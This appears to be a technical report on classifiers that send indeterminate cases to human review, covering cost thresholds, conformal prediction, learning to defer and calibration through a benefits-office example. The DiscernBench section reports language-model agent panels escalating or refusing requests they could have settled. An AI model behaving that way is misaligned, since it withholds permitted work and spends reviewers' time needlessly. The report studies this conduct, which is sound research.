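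A fixed review cost is another simplification. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that the classical model assumes a fixed cost per deferral and an immediate human answer, whereas real reviews wait in a queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost for reviewers' time, so a review is worthwhile only at a higher risk of error. If a backlog raised the office's cost per review from 4 to 10, the thresholds, assuming perfect reviewers, would move to 0.90 and 0.25.

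Somebody also has to estimate the losses, which Liu and colleagues call a main difficulty in applying the method. The office can look up what it loses on a wrong payment, but the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal, and the figure of 40 is a judgement of how much that harm matters. If the right figure were 400, because a refused family may lose its home, the lower threshold would fall to 0.01. Caseworkers would then check every refusal in the table, and their reviews would rise from 1,200 a day to 4,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) treats such weights as decisions about risk that an organisation must fix before it looks at test results. Otherwise it could easily pick the figure that produces a convenient workload.

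### Minimum cost, an error ceiling or a review budget

An organisation that can't agree on costs can set a target instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three approaches. The organisation can minimise total cost, as above. It can set a ceiling on the average loss from automated decisions and automate as many cases as the ceiling allows. Or it can fix the share of cases it automates (the coverage), and so its review budget, and minimise the average loss on those cases. The last two approaches don't require a cost for each review, which Franc and colleagues note is hard to set when mistakes and reviews are measured in different units, such as injuries and hours.

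Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy for all three problems is to calculate the expected loss from deciding each case automatically, then send cases to human review if that loss exceeds a cut-off. Only the cut-off differs between the problems. When the aim is to minimise cost and reviewers are perfect, the cut-off equals the cost of a review. For the office, any cut-off *k* sets the upper threshold at 1 − k/100 and the lower at k/40.

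The proof compares strategies that measure loss in the same way, but targets used in practice often measure it differently. The automated error rate a supplier would report counts a wrong payment and a wrong refusal as one mistake each. Setting thresholds to meet a ceiling on that rate therefore means ranking applications by their chance of a mistake, which puts the two thresholds equally far from 0.5, as in Chow's rule. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) similarly chooses the pair of thresholds that gives the most correct decisions within a limit on expected reviews, and mentions weighted costs as an alternative.

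The next table applies these rules to the office's 10,000 applications, with perfect reviewers and without splitting any score group.

| Rule | Scores sent to review | Reviews | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 | 1,200 | 176 | 17,840 |
| Automated error of 1.5% at most | all except 0.99 and 0.02 | 3,600 | 88 | 20,320 |
| Automated error of 2.5% at most | 0.60, 0.20 | 800 | 216 | 20,240 |
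| 800 reviews, lowest cost | 0.90, 0.60 | 800 | 256 | 19,440 |
| 800 reviews, fewest mistakes | 0.60, 0.20 | 800 | 216 | 20,240 |

Both ceilings cost more than the minimum because the strict one requires reviews that cost more than they save, while the loose one omits reviews that would save more than they cost. A ceiling of 2% happens to give the minimum cost, but the office couldn't have known that without working out the costs.

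With 800 reviews available, the two versions of the budget rule select different applicants. An applicant who scores 0.20 is more likely to be wrongly refused than one who scores 0.90 is to be wrongly paid. But a wrong payment costs more, so reviewing the applicants at 0.90 saves more money. The cheaper rule prevents 40 wrong payments a day but allows 80 wrong refusals, so it makes 40 more mistakes overall. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether 40 was the right cost to assign to a wrong refusal, so setting a budget doesn't remove the need to weigh one kind of error against the other. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces stated costs with two limits on rejection rates, but someone still has to choose those limits.

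Limiting a desk to 800 reviews has the same effect as raising the cost of a review from the stated 4 to between 8 and 10, because at that cost the minimum-cost policy is to review only the scores of 0.90 and 0.60. An office with room for 2,000 reviews would leave 800 of them unused under the minimum-cost rule. The budget rule of Yu and colleagues would also leave them unused, because it reviews the cases with the largest expected savings and stops when another review would save nothing. If the caseworkers' salaries are already paid, though, an extra review costs almost nothing until the desk reaches capacity. It would then make sense to give the caseworkers some of the applications scoring 0.97, provided they decide more than about 93% of these correctly.

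When the mix of applications changes, minimum-cost thresholds stay the same and the number of reviews changes. A fixed budget keeps the number of reviews constant by moving the thresholds, so an applicant whom staff would have reviewed on a quiet Monday may get an automatic refusal on a busy Tuesday.

A ceiling on average error can also let the machine accept riskier cases when more easy ones arrive. Suppose the ceiling is 2%, and one day the office receives 4,000 extra easy applications, all scoring 0.99, which pull automated error down to 1.7%. The machine can now also accept the 400 applicants who score 0.90 and keep the error at 1.9%, though each of those acceptances still has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The office can prevent this by limiting the chance of error on each case instead of the average, which means returning to fixed thresholds.

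## Methods for deciding which cases are indeterminate

So far the benefits office has picked out indeterminate cases by comparing a score with two thresholds. Engineers also use four other methods, and the choice often depends on what data they have.

| Method | A case is indeterminate when | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | the classifier's best answer has too low a probability | past cases with correct answers |
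| Learned third class | the classifier predicts "indeterminate" as an answer in its own right | past cases, some of them labelled "indeterminate" |
| Learning to defer | a reviewer is likely to do better than the machine | past cases with correct answers and reviewers' decisions |
| Conformal prediction | comparison with past cases rules out neither answer | a separate set of past cases with correct answers |
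| Disagreement | several models, or several answers from one model, conflict | several models or repeated answers, plus cases with correct answers for choosing a cut-off |

### A threshold on confidence

The simplest method sets one cut-off on the probability of the classifier's most probable answer. For a yes/no question, this gives two thresholds equally far from 0.5, as in Chow's rule.

With three or more possible answers, different measures of doubt can rank cases differently. For example, if a classifier sorts letters into complaints, appeals and changes of address, it might give one letter probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another 50%, 25% and 25%. The two are equally doubtful by top probability, but the first is more doubtful by margin, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the second by entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. *Auditable Decision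 Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Palamadai Chandrasekaran, 2026) withheld the least certain 10% of a model's answers by each measure in turn, and the scores on the remaining answers differed by less than a thousandth.

A confidence threshold works less well on unfamiliar cases. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, distinguish rejecting a case because it lies between two answers (ambiguity) from rejecting it because the training data held little or nothing like it (novelty). A low top probability is a sign of ambiguity, but a novel case can get a very confident score. For example, logistic regression adds up weighted facts, and low income counts towards eligibility. An applicant who reports a business loss far larger than any in the training data may therefore score close to 1, even though the data included no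 one like her.

### Forcing answers on wildlife images

A system can handle novelty by deciding a case only when it has similar past cases to draw on. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to wildlife surveys, which produce more images than ecologists can check. A detector marks every region of an image that might contain an animal. The system then names the species, clears the region as background, or defers it to an expert.

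The system compares each region with the five to eleven most similar regions that an expert has already labelled. It names a species only if more than two-thirds of them have that species' label and the region resembles a labelled example of the species about as closely as those examples resemble one another. If it can't name a species, it uses a second image model to find the closest matches and clears the region if more than two-thirds of them are background. It defers all other regions to human review.

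Potlapally and colleagues used two sets of camera-trap images to compare leaving the deferred regions for an expert with forcing an automatic answer on them. They made the comparison after using up to 800 expert labels.

| | ENA24, deferred | ENA24, forced | LoTE-Animal, deferred | LoTE-Animal, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of regions that need an expert | 20.3% | 7.2% | 19.6% | 2.0% |
| Share of automatic decisions that are wrong | 7.2% | 14.4% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
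| Share of animals wrongly cleared as background | 2.3% | 7.3% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| Share of animals correctly named without an expert | 74.1% | 79.3% | 74.4% | 81.6% |

The first two rows give a rough error rate for the forced decisions alone. On ENA24, forcing an answer on 13% of the regions added mistakes on about 7.7% of all regions, so nearly 59% of the forced answers were wrong. On LoTE-Animal the figure was about 55%. Review therefore prevents more than one mistake for every two cases reviewed, compared with one for every five in the benefits office. But Potlapally and colleagues simulated the expert with the datasets' own reference labels, so their expert never made a mistake. A real ecologist might also struggle with a blurred animal half hidden by leaves.

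On ENA24, plain confidence thresholds left more regions needing an expert than the full method did. The full method left 20.3%, compared with 33.0% for a threshold on the votes of similar images and 44.8% for a threshold on logistic regression. On an easier set of aerial images with only two species, the full method left more regions needing an expert (1.9%) than logistic regression did (1.3%).

### A third class learned from examples

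Engineers can also label some training cases "indeterminate" and train the classifier to predict that label like any other. The classifier then outputs three probabilities for each new case. Palamadai Chandrasekaran built such a model, which outputs YES, NO or TBD. The model uses BERT, an older language model that classifies text but doesn't write it, and processes at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

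The roughly 419,000 training examples come mostly from two public collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI. Annotators had judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open, and Palamadai Chandrasekaran relabelled these judgements YES, NO and TBD. For example, saying that a manager approved one new project leaves open whether the manager approved all of them, so that pair is TBD. The model got 82.6% of 44,597 test cases right.

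| Correct label | Model answered YES | Model answered NO | Model answered TBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 12,539 | 994 | 1,350 |
| NO | 1,014 | 13,108 | 1,528 |
| TBD | 1,729 | 1,143 | 11,192 |

The model labelled 2,872 of the 14,064 true TBD cases (20.4%) as YES or NO. In a working system, these cases would be decided automatically when they should have gone to human review. Overall, 16.0% of the model's 30,527 YES or NO labels were wrong, and TBD cases made up 59% of those errors.

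An operator can set a probability threshold and act only on a YES or NO that meets it, which would catch some mistakes. For example, one test pair called a man named Bauerstein clever and then old, and the model answered NO with a probability of 0.715, although the first sentence doesn't mention his age. But when the model wrongly answered YES to TBD cases, its average probability was 0.74, so a threshold high enough to stop most of these errors would probably also escalate many correct answers.

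Palamadai Chandrasekaran compares the model with a "forced binary" version, which is the same model with its TBD answer removed. Almost a third of the correct answers in the test are TBD. The measure is macro F1, which scores each label from 0 to 1 on how accurately and completely the model finds it, then averages the three scores. The three-way model scored 0.825 and the binary version 0.495. The binary version scores zero for TBD because it cannot give that answer, and it must put every TBD case under YES or NO, which lowers those scores too. Even a binary classifier that got every true YES and NO right could not have scored above 0.563 on this test.

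A fair comparison would be between the three-way model and a separately trained yes/no classifier with thresholds set to escalate the same share of cases, about 32%. Palamadai Chandrasekaran lists comparisons with separately trained alternatives as future work. The tests that withheld 10% of answers don't provide this comparison, because they applied thresholds to the three-way model and left the withheld cases out of the score.

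The labels are a bigger problem for using the result in an office. They record whether one sentence is enough to confirm or rule out another, and no reviewer decided a real case. A caseworker may need five minutes to settle an application that its text leaves open. The labels also don't show which cases the classifier is likely to get wrong. The model confused YES with NO 2,008 times on pairs that annotators considered clear, and human review would have been useful for those pairs.

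An office could build better labels from its own files, for example by marking as indeterminate every application where a caseworker had to request more evidence. It would need to check that the mix of labels matched its real workload, because a model trained on data in which a third of cases are indeterminate may escalate about a third of whatever it receives.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer compares the expected loss from a review with the expected loss from an automatic decision for each case. It can therefore send the office's missing-payslip cases to staff and decide its complicated self-employed cases automatically, even when both score 0.60. To estimate both losses, engineers need the facts, the correct answer and the reviewer's decision for each past case.

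Suitable records are hard to get. An office that already escalates cases has reviewers' decisions only for those inside its indeterminate band. To learn how reviewers would handle the rest, it would have to send them a random sample of those cases too. It also needs correct answers from another source, such as audits or appeals. If it treats reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, reviewers are always right by definition, and the system will learn to send them too many cases.

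The number of records needed grows with the number of case types and reviewers. If a caseworker gets 45 of 50 self-employed applications right, her true accuracy on them could easily be eight percentage points above or below 90%. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to use fewer records by supplementing a few past decisions from each expert with synthetic ones. Its experts are simulated, though, and each is always right about certain classes of image and always wrong about the others.

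*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses labels from real people, sorted into three groups, but adds artificial errors so that each group is good at different kinds of image. The method sent images to the more suitable groups. Differences between real caseworkers are probably smaller and harder to learn. Staff also leave, gain experience and get tired, so estimates of what each person is good at go out of date.

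### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked cut-off with a limit on how often the system may miss the correct answer. Engineers set aside calibration cases, which are past cases with known answers that they didn't use for training. They score how strange the correct answer is for each one, for example as one minus the classifier's probability for that answer. For a new case, the system scores both possible answers in the same way. It rules out an answer if the share of calibration cases with scores at least as high is no more than a chosen limit, ε.

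The answers that remain form the prediction set. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it. If it contains both, the case is ambiguous and therefore indeterminate. If it is empty, neither answer looks normal. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat this as novelty, and such a case should also go to a person.

Suppose the benefits office calibrates on 10,000 applications with the same mix of scores as before, and sets ε at 2%. One applicant scores 0.60. If she is eligible, her strangeness is 0.40, and 7.0% of the calibration cases are at least that strange. If she isn't eligible, her strangeness is 0.60, and 4.6% are at least that strange. Both shares are above 2%, so the system keeps both answers and her case is indeterminate. For an applicant who scores 0.97, the share for "not eligible" is only 1.5%, so the system rules that answer out and pays her.

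Applying this to everyone escalates the applications that score 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, the same 1,200 that the cost calculation escalated. The match is a coincidence, because this method doesn't use costs. At an ε of 5%, no application would be indeterminate. With this measure of strangeness, conformal prediction on a yes/no question is a confidence threshold with a cut-off chosen from calibration data. It doesn't make the classifier better at telling hard cases from easy ones.

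### Why 95% coverage can mean 5.7% error

If new cases resemble the calibration cases, prediction sets contain the correct answer at least 1 − ε of the time, or at least 95% when ε is 5%. Specialists call this rate coverage, but coverage also means the share of cases decided automatically. The guarantee applies to all cases, including those sent to review, so more than 5% of automatic decisions can be wrong.

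Suppose 12% of sets hold both answers and none are empty. Out of 10,000 cases, up to 500 sets may miss the correct answer. The 1,200 sets with both answers can't miss it, so all 500 misses fall among the 8,800 automatic decisions. That is an error rate of 5.7%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the general formula for a version of the method in which the miss rate is exactly ε:

automated error = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one answer

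If 12% of sets hold both answers and none are empty, the error rate among automated decisions is 0.05/0.88, or 5.7%. If 40% of sets held both answers, it would be 8.3%, although the guaranteed coverage would still be 95%. Empty sets lower the automated error rate, because each one counts as a miss but is not decided automatically. With 2% of sets empty and 12% holding both answers, the rate falls to 0.03/0.86, or 3.5%. An office can estimate this rate for a large batch of new cases before it learns any of the correct answers, by counting the sets of each size.

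The guarantee is also an average over all cases. In the office's example with ε at 2%, the sets miss the correct answer for 1.8% of all applicants, but for 3.0% of ineligible applicants. A "Mondrian" version of the method fixes this by calibrating each category separately, but it needs enough calibration cases in every category.

New cases must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the combined list is equally probable. A change in the benefit rules or a wave of redundancies would break this assumption. With only 500 calibration cases and ε at 5%, the true miss rate could easily be 6%. The office also cannot always get the escalation rate it wants. In one test, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used a simple classifier on chemical data, and no value of ε brought the share of rejected cases below about 60%.

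### Disagreement between models or samples

Engineers can train several classifiers on different samples of the past data and escalate any case on which the classifiers disagree. This method needs no "indeterminate" labels and no records of reviewers' decisions. But classifiers trained on similar data can all give the same wrong answer, and the case is then not escalated.

For language models, engineers usually compare repeated answers from the same model. They could instead score an answer by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token, but this penalises long answers, and the probability of one answer is split among its different wordings. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that wording and length can distort such scores even after averaging. Engineers can also ask the model how confident it is, but *NoisyCoconut* (2026) reports that stated confidence can be poorly calibrated, particularly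 in models trained to follow instructions.

To measure disagreement, the engineer asks the model the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in its output. A second model usually groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so that "she qualifies" and "the applicant is eligible" count as one answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across these groups. It is 0 bits if all ten answers agree, 0.72 bits if they split eight to two, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two groups. The system sends cases above a cut-off to human review.

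Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't help when it has learned something false, because it may give the same wrong answer every time. Having a model check its own work has a similar weakness. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking was a better guide than answer probabilities for several models on school science questions. It was much less reliable on questions designed around common misconceptions, and for several models it was worse than the probabilities. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the misconceptions may not fully explain the result.

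Another method is to give the model the option to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested four models on questions, first without this option and then with it. The models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than a calibrated score did, but each measure helped predict abstention even when the other was already known.

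### Training a model to abstain or adding a threshold

Published scores rarely show whether it is better to train a language model to abstain or to let it answer and then withhold doubtful answers, because the models answer different shares of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. They used three small models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

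The comparison covered three kinds of abstention training. R-Tuning trains a model on examples that include "I don't know" answers. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for abstaining. UCPO adjusts its rewards during training. The other methods used a threshold to decide when to abstain, based either on semantic entropy or on the output of a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether its answer is right. The table gives the average share of answered questions that were wrong.

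| Trained method that sets the coverage | Error of that method | Original model with semantic entropy | Original model with a probe | Model trained for accuracy, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, default reward | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL was the only trained method to beat a threshold on the original model. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the withheld questions the original model would have got wrong. The share was 84.3% for TruthRL, 84.6% for semantic entropy and 59.5% for a threshold on average token probability. TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing when to abstain. It had a lower error rate because the training also made its answers more accurate. Training a model only for accuracy and then adding a probe gave a slightly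 lower average error than TruthRL, though TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons across its three reward settings.

For an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers, the larger difference between setting a threshold and training a model to abstain is control over how many cases go to review. The organisation can change a threshold whenever reviewers have too many cases. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage, the share of questions it answered, by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings, and a lower reward for abstaining didn't always make the model answer more often.

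Of the two threshold methods, semantic entropy needs several answers to every question, while a probe needs a set of answers marked right or wrong but adds little work afterwards. Training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so engineers should refit the probe whenever they update the model. Every error rate in the table is above 20%, which would be far too high for a benefits office. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested larger models or tasks beyond short factual questions.

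### Language models that can refuse or escalate

Deciding whether to carry out a request is harder than answering a factual question. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested eight language models on 600 scenarios drawn from public reports, including aviation and emergency-management cases. Each scenario's request was worded in four ways, giving 2,400 cases. The model had to cooperate, refuse or escalate, and each was the correct choice in about a third of cases. In one scenario, a chief pilot assigns another pilot to a night passenger flight, but the assigned pilot lacks the required night training for that type of aircraft. The correct choice is to refuse, because the assigned pilot knows he lacks the training and has the standing to turn the flight down himself.

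The models working alone chose correctly 59.1% of the time on average. They escalated 3.8% of the cases they should have settled by cooperating or refusing. Sheshanarayana and Magar then had three specialist agents, all running on the same model, examine the request for policy violations, hidden harm and the need for oversight. A final agent read their opinions and made the decision. Unnecessary escalations rose to 28.3%, and correct choices fell to 55.5%. On a sample of 600 cases, the majority choice of three human annotators was correct 96.0% of the time, with an unnecessary escalation rate of 0.5%.

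Many of the newly escalated requests had previously been refused. The panel version escalated 66.2% of the requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash had refused when working alone, and 47.9% of those it had cooperated with. Refusing and escalating both stop the request for the moment, but escalating uses a person's time on a case the machine may have had the authority to settle. The effect varied widely between models, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, made no such changes.

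Part of the increase came from how the final agent combined the opinions. Mistral Small escalated 69.8% of the time when only one specialist recommended escalation, but cooperated 0.2% of the time when only one recommended cooperation. The final agent had been instructed not to escalate merely because the specialists disagreed. A simple majority vote of the specialists' first opinions cut Mistral Small's unnecessary escalations from 45.7% to 15.3%, excluding cases without a majority.

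Sheshanarayana and Magar measured the effect of adding specialists. They did not measure the effect of adding the option to escalate, because every set-up included it. Measuring that effect would require running the same models on the same requests without the option. They ran each model only once in each set-up, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

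## Calibration of the scores behind the third category

The office's thresholds of 0.96 and 0.10 make sense only if about 97 of every 100 applicants who score 0.97 are eligible. A classifier can sort applicants well without this property, so engineers have to compare its scores with known outcomes.

### Measuring calibration

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. Engineers test this on cases with known answers, grouping the cases into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its cases that are true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) plots that share against the average score in a reliability diagram. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high.

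Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |share true − average score|

Suppose the office determines the correct answer for every application it receives on one day. That would be expensive, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Score | Applications | Eligible | Share eligible | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
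| 0.99 | 4,000 | 3,960 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 2,000 | 1,800 | **0.90** | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 320 | **0.80** | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 400 | 140 | **0.35** | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 0.07 | 400 | 28 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 2,400 | 48 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 6,656 | 0.67 | | 0.028 |

The system accepts all 2,000 applicants who score 0.97, and 200 of them are ineligible instead of the expected 60. Accepting one of these applicants costs 10 on average, while a review costs 4, so the office loses 12,000 a day by not reviewing this group. The error rate for automated decisions is 3.6% instead of 2%. The averages look good despite these errors, since the mean score is 0.6656, exactly the share of applicants who are eligible, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is under three percentage points. Reviewers will not notice the errors either,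 because the system sends them only uncertain cases.

The largest gap is among applicants who score 0.60, who are eligible 80% of the time. It does no harm because both figures are inside the indeterminate band, so these applicants go to staff either way. Maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, measures only the largest gap and would lead the engineers to focus on the wrong group.

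### Errors near the thresholds

An error in a score matters when it puts a case on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose 75 of 100 applicants are eligible, and a classifier gives each of those 75 a score of 0.749 and each of the other 25 a score of 0.751. Every score is within 0.001 of 0.75, which would be a perfectly calibrated score for the whole group. Yet an office with a single threshold of 0.75 would refuse everyone who is eligible and pay everyone who isn't. This is a version of an example in Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*

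Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure called Cutoff Calibration Error. It is the largest total gap over any continuous range of scores, with positive and negative gaps allowed to cancel. For the office, it is 0.014. They prove that a low value limits how much a decision-maker could gain by converting the scores in any way that keeps their order. For the office's choice between accepting and not accepting, the limit is 28,000 a day, and the actual loss was 12,000.

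The new measure is also easier to estimate than ECE. The office's ECE was simple to calculate because there were only seven scores. Real classifiers may give almost every applicant a different score, and the calculated ECE then depends on how the engineers group the scores into bins. Rossellini and colleagues note that the usual estimates of ECE are unstable and biased.

### Calibration and ranking

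An office that can review exactly 800 applications a day only needs scores that rank applications correctly by how much they would benefit from review, because it can then take the top 800. If the office uses thresholds derived from costs instead, the scores must also be calibrated.

A system's scores can be calibrated on average but rank cases badly, or the reverse. If the office gave every applicant a score of 0.67, its scores would be calibrated on average but useless for choosing whom to review. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which worked on 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. Still, it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it did resolve. Someone with time to check only a few of its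 attempts could make some use of that ranking, but a rule that accepted every result above a stated 60% would probably accept mostly failed attempts.

Most recalibration methods keep the order of the scores, so they can't fix a bad ranking. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured the gap between real systems and an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong ones. They found that order-preserving recalibration did little to close this gap. A better ranking needs new information, such as features of the case or the predictions of several models.

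With unequal losses, though, recalibration can change which cases a fixed budget should cover, because it can reorder the expected losses without reordering the scores. If the scores are taken at face value, the expected loss is 8 for refusing an applicant who scores 0.20 and 10 for accepting one who scores 0.90. But the day's results show that 35% of applicants who score 0.20 are eligible, so the expected loss from refusing one is 14. An office with 800 reviews should therefore use 400 of them on this group instead of on the applicants who score 0.90.

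Wrong answers with high confidence are the hardest cases for any review budget. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing which answers to financial questions a person should check, including the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct and a probe of the model's internal state. With a budget to review 20% of answers, the probe caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors than the probability method for one model and 12 points more for another. For a third model, whose outputs were already informative, the probe did no better than a combination of output signals.

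### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Neural networks are overconfident partly because of how they are trained. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues observed this in an image classifier whose test error rate fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities became less accurate.

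Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct miscalibrated scores. Engineers divide the logit, the raw number behind each probability, by a constant T, which they fit on a separate set of cases with known answers. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the best T is typically above 1, because deep classifiers are commonly overconfident. For a yes/no question, a T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

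However, a single constant can't fix an error that affects only some scores. For the office, a T of 1.58 would turn 0.97 into the correct 0.90, but it would also turn 0.99, which was already right, into 0.95, so the system would send the 4,000 safest applications to staff. In practice, engineers would pick the T that best fits all the scores, which would leave the 0.97 group partly uncorrected. Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another, has a similar limitation.

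Isotonic regression follows the data more closely. It replaces each score with the observed share of true cases near that score, but never gives a higher score a lower probability. If 91% of sampled applicants who score 0.90 are eligible but only 89% of those who score 0.97 are, the method pools the two groups and gives both their joint rate, which is 89.3% for the group sizes in the table. Rossellini and colleagues prove a bound on the Cutoff Calibration Error of isotonic regression and construct a case where Platt scaling fails to control this error even with unlimited data. The drawback of isotonic regression is that pooled cases become ties, so the office can no longer tell an applicant at 0.97 from one at 0.90. Where the office has few past cases, the steps between probabilities are mostly noise.

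Correcting the scores also changes how many cases staff receive. Moving the 0.97 group into the indeterminate band raises reviews from 1,200 a day to 3,200. If staff can review only 1,200, the office needs more staff or must accept more errors.

### Language models' stated confidence

An office that uses a language model could ask it how confident it is. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. Their calibration depended strongly on the difficulty of the task. Most of the models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. In the hardest version of a task about life expectancy, the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, and they stated 34.2% confidence when the true chance of being right was 9.6%.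 People show the same pattern. This is a problem for an indeterminate category, because hard cases get scores that are too high and may escape review, while easy ones take up reviewers' time.

Some of this overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after this training. In chat format, the trained versions' average accuracy was 73%, up from 68%, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22, up from 0.06. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the identical answer presented as a user's, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how they were asked about their confidence. A simple improvement is therefore to show the model its answer as if someone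 else had written it before asking how confident it is.

Calibration varies widely among newer models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on naming the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5's stated confidence averaged 14.9%, and its accuracy was 16.9%. The corresponding figures were 22.3% and 14.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, and 43% and 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports expected calibration error (ECE) values from 0.067 for GPT-5 Standard to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and its human tester did better than any of the models.

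A confidence threshold is of little use if a model scores nearly every answer above it. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. On clean inputs, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Recalibration could lower the scores to 83%, but it couldn't identify the 17% that were wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could tell an author's age, and found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either gave no information about whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

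Badly calibrated confidence can also waste reviews. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model sorted patients' treatments into successive lines of therapy and reviewers checked its work. The remaining error, as estimated from the model's stated confidence, stayed above 5% until reviewers had checked 84% of the patients, but the actual error was already below 5% when they had checked 63%. A team that relied on this estimate to meet a 5% target would have reviewed about a fifth of the patients unnecessarily.

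### Changed data

Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used for calibration come from the same population as the cases the system will decide. Benefits offices can't count on that. Suppose the share of eligible applicants falls from two-thirds to a half, perhaps because a news report prompts many ineligible people to apply, while applications from each group look the same as before. The odds of eligibility at every score then halve. An applicant who scores 0.97 is now eligible about 94% of the time, and accepting her costs 5.8 on average instead of 3. The upper threshold is now in the wrong place, even though the classifier distinguishes the two groups as well as before.

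This change is easy to correct once somebody knows the new share. A change in the rules is harder to correct because it can alter what a given income or household size implies about eligibility, and the old scores may then rank people in the wrong order too.

### Groups within the average

A score can be correct on average but wrong for each group of applicants who receive it. On the day described earlier, 97% of the 2,000 applicants who scored 0.97 were eligible. Perhaps 1,600 of them were employees, of whom 99% were eligible, and 400 were self-employed, of whom 89% were. The reliability diagram shows no gap, yet accepting the self-employed applicants costs 11 each on average. The office would have to calibrate the two groups separately to see this, and smaller groups have fewer past cases to use.

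*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that withholding uncertain answers generally improves average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. The wider gap goes unnoticed unless someone checks accuracy for each group. The effect was less of a problem when the model started out equally accurate for all groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the wider gap to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), withholding uncertain predictions of income improved overall accuracy but left false-negative rates as much as 40 percentage points apart, with the widest gap between white men and Black women.

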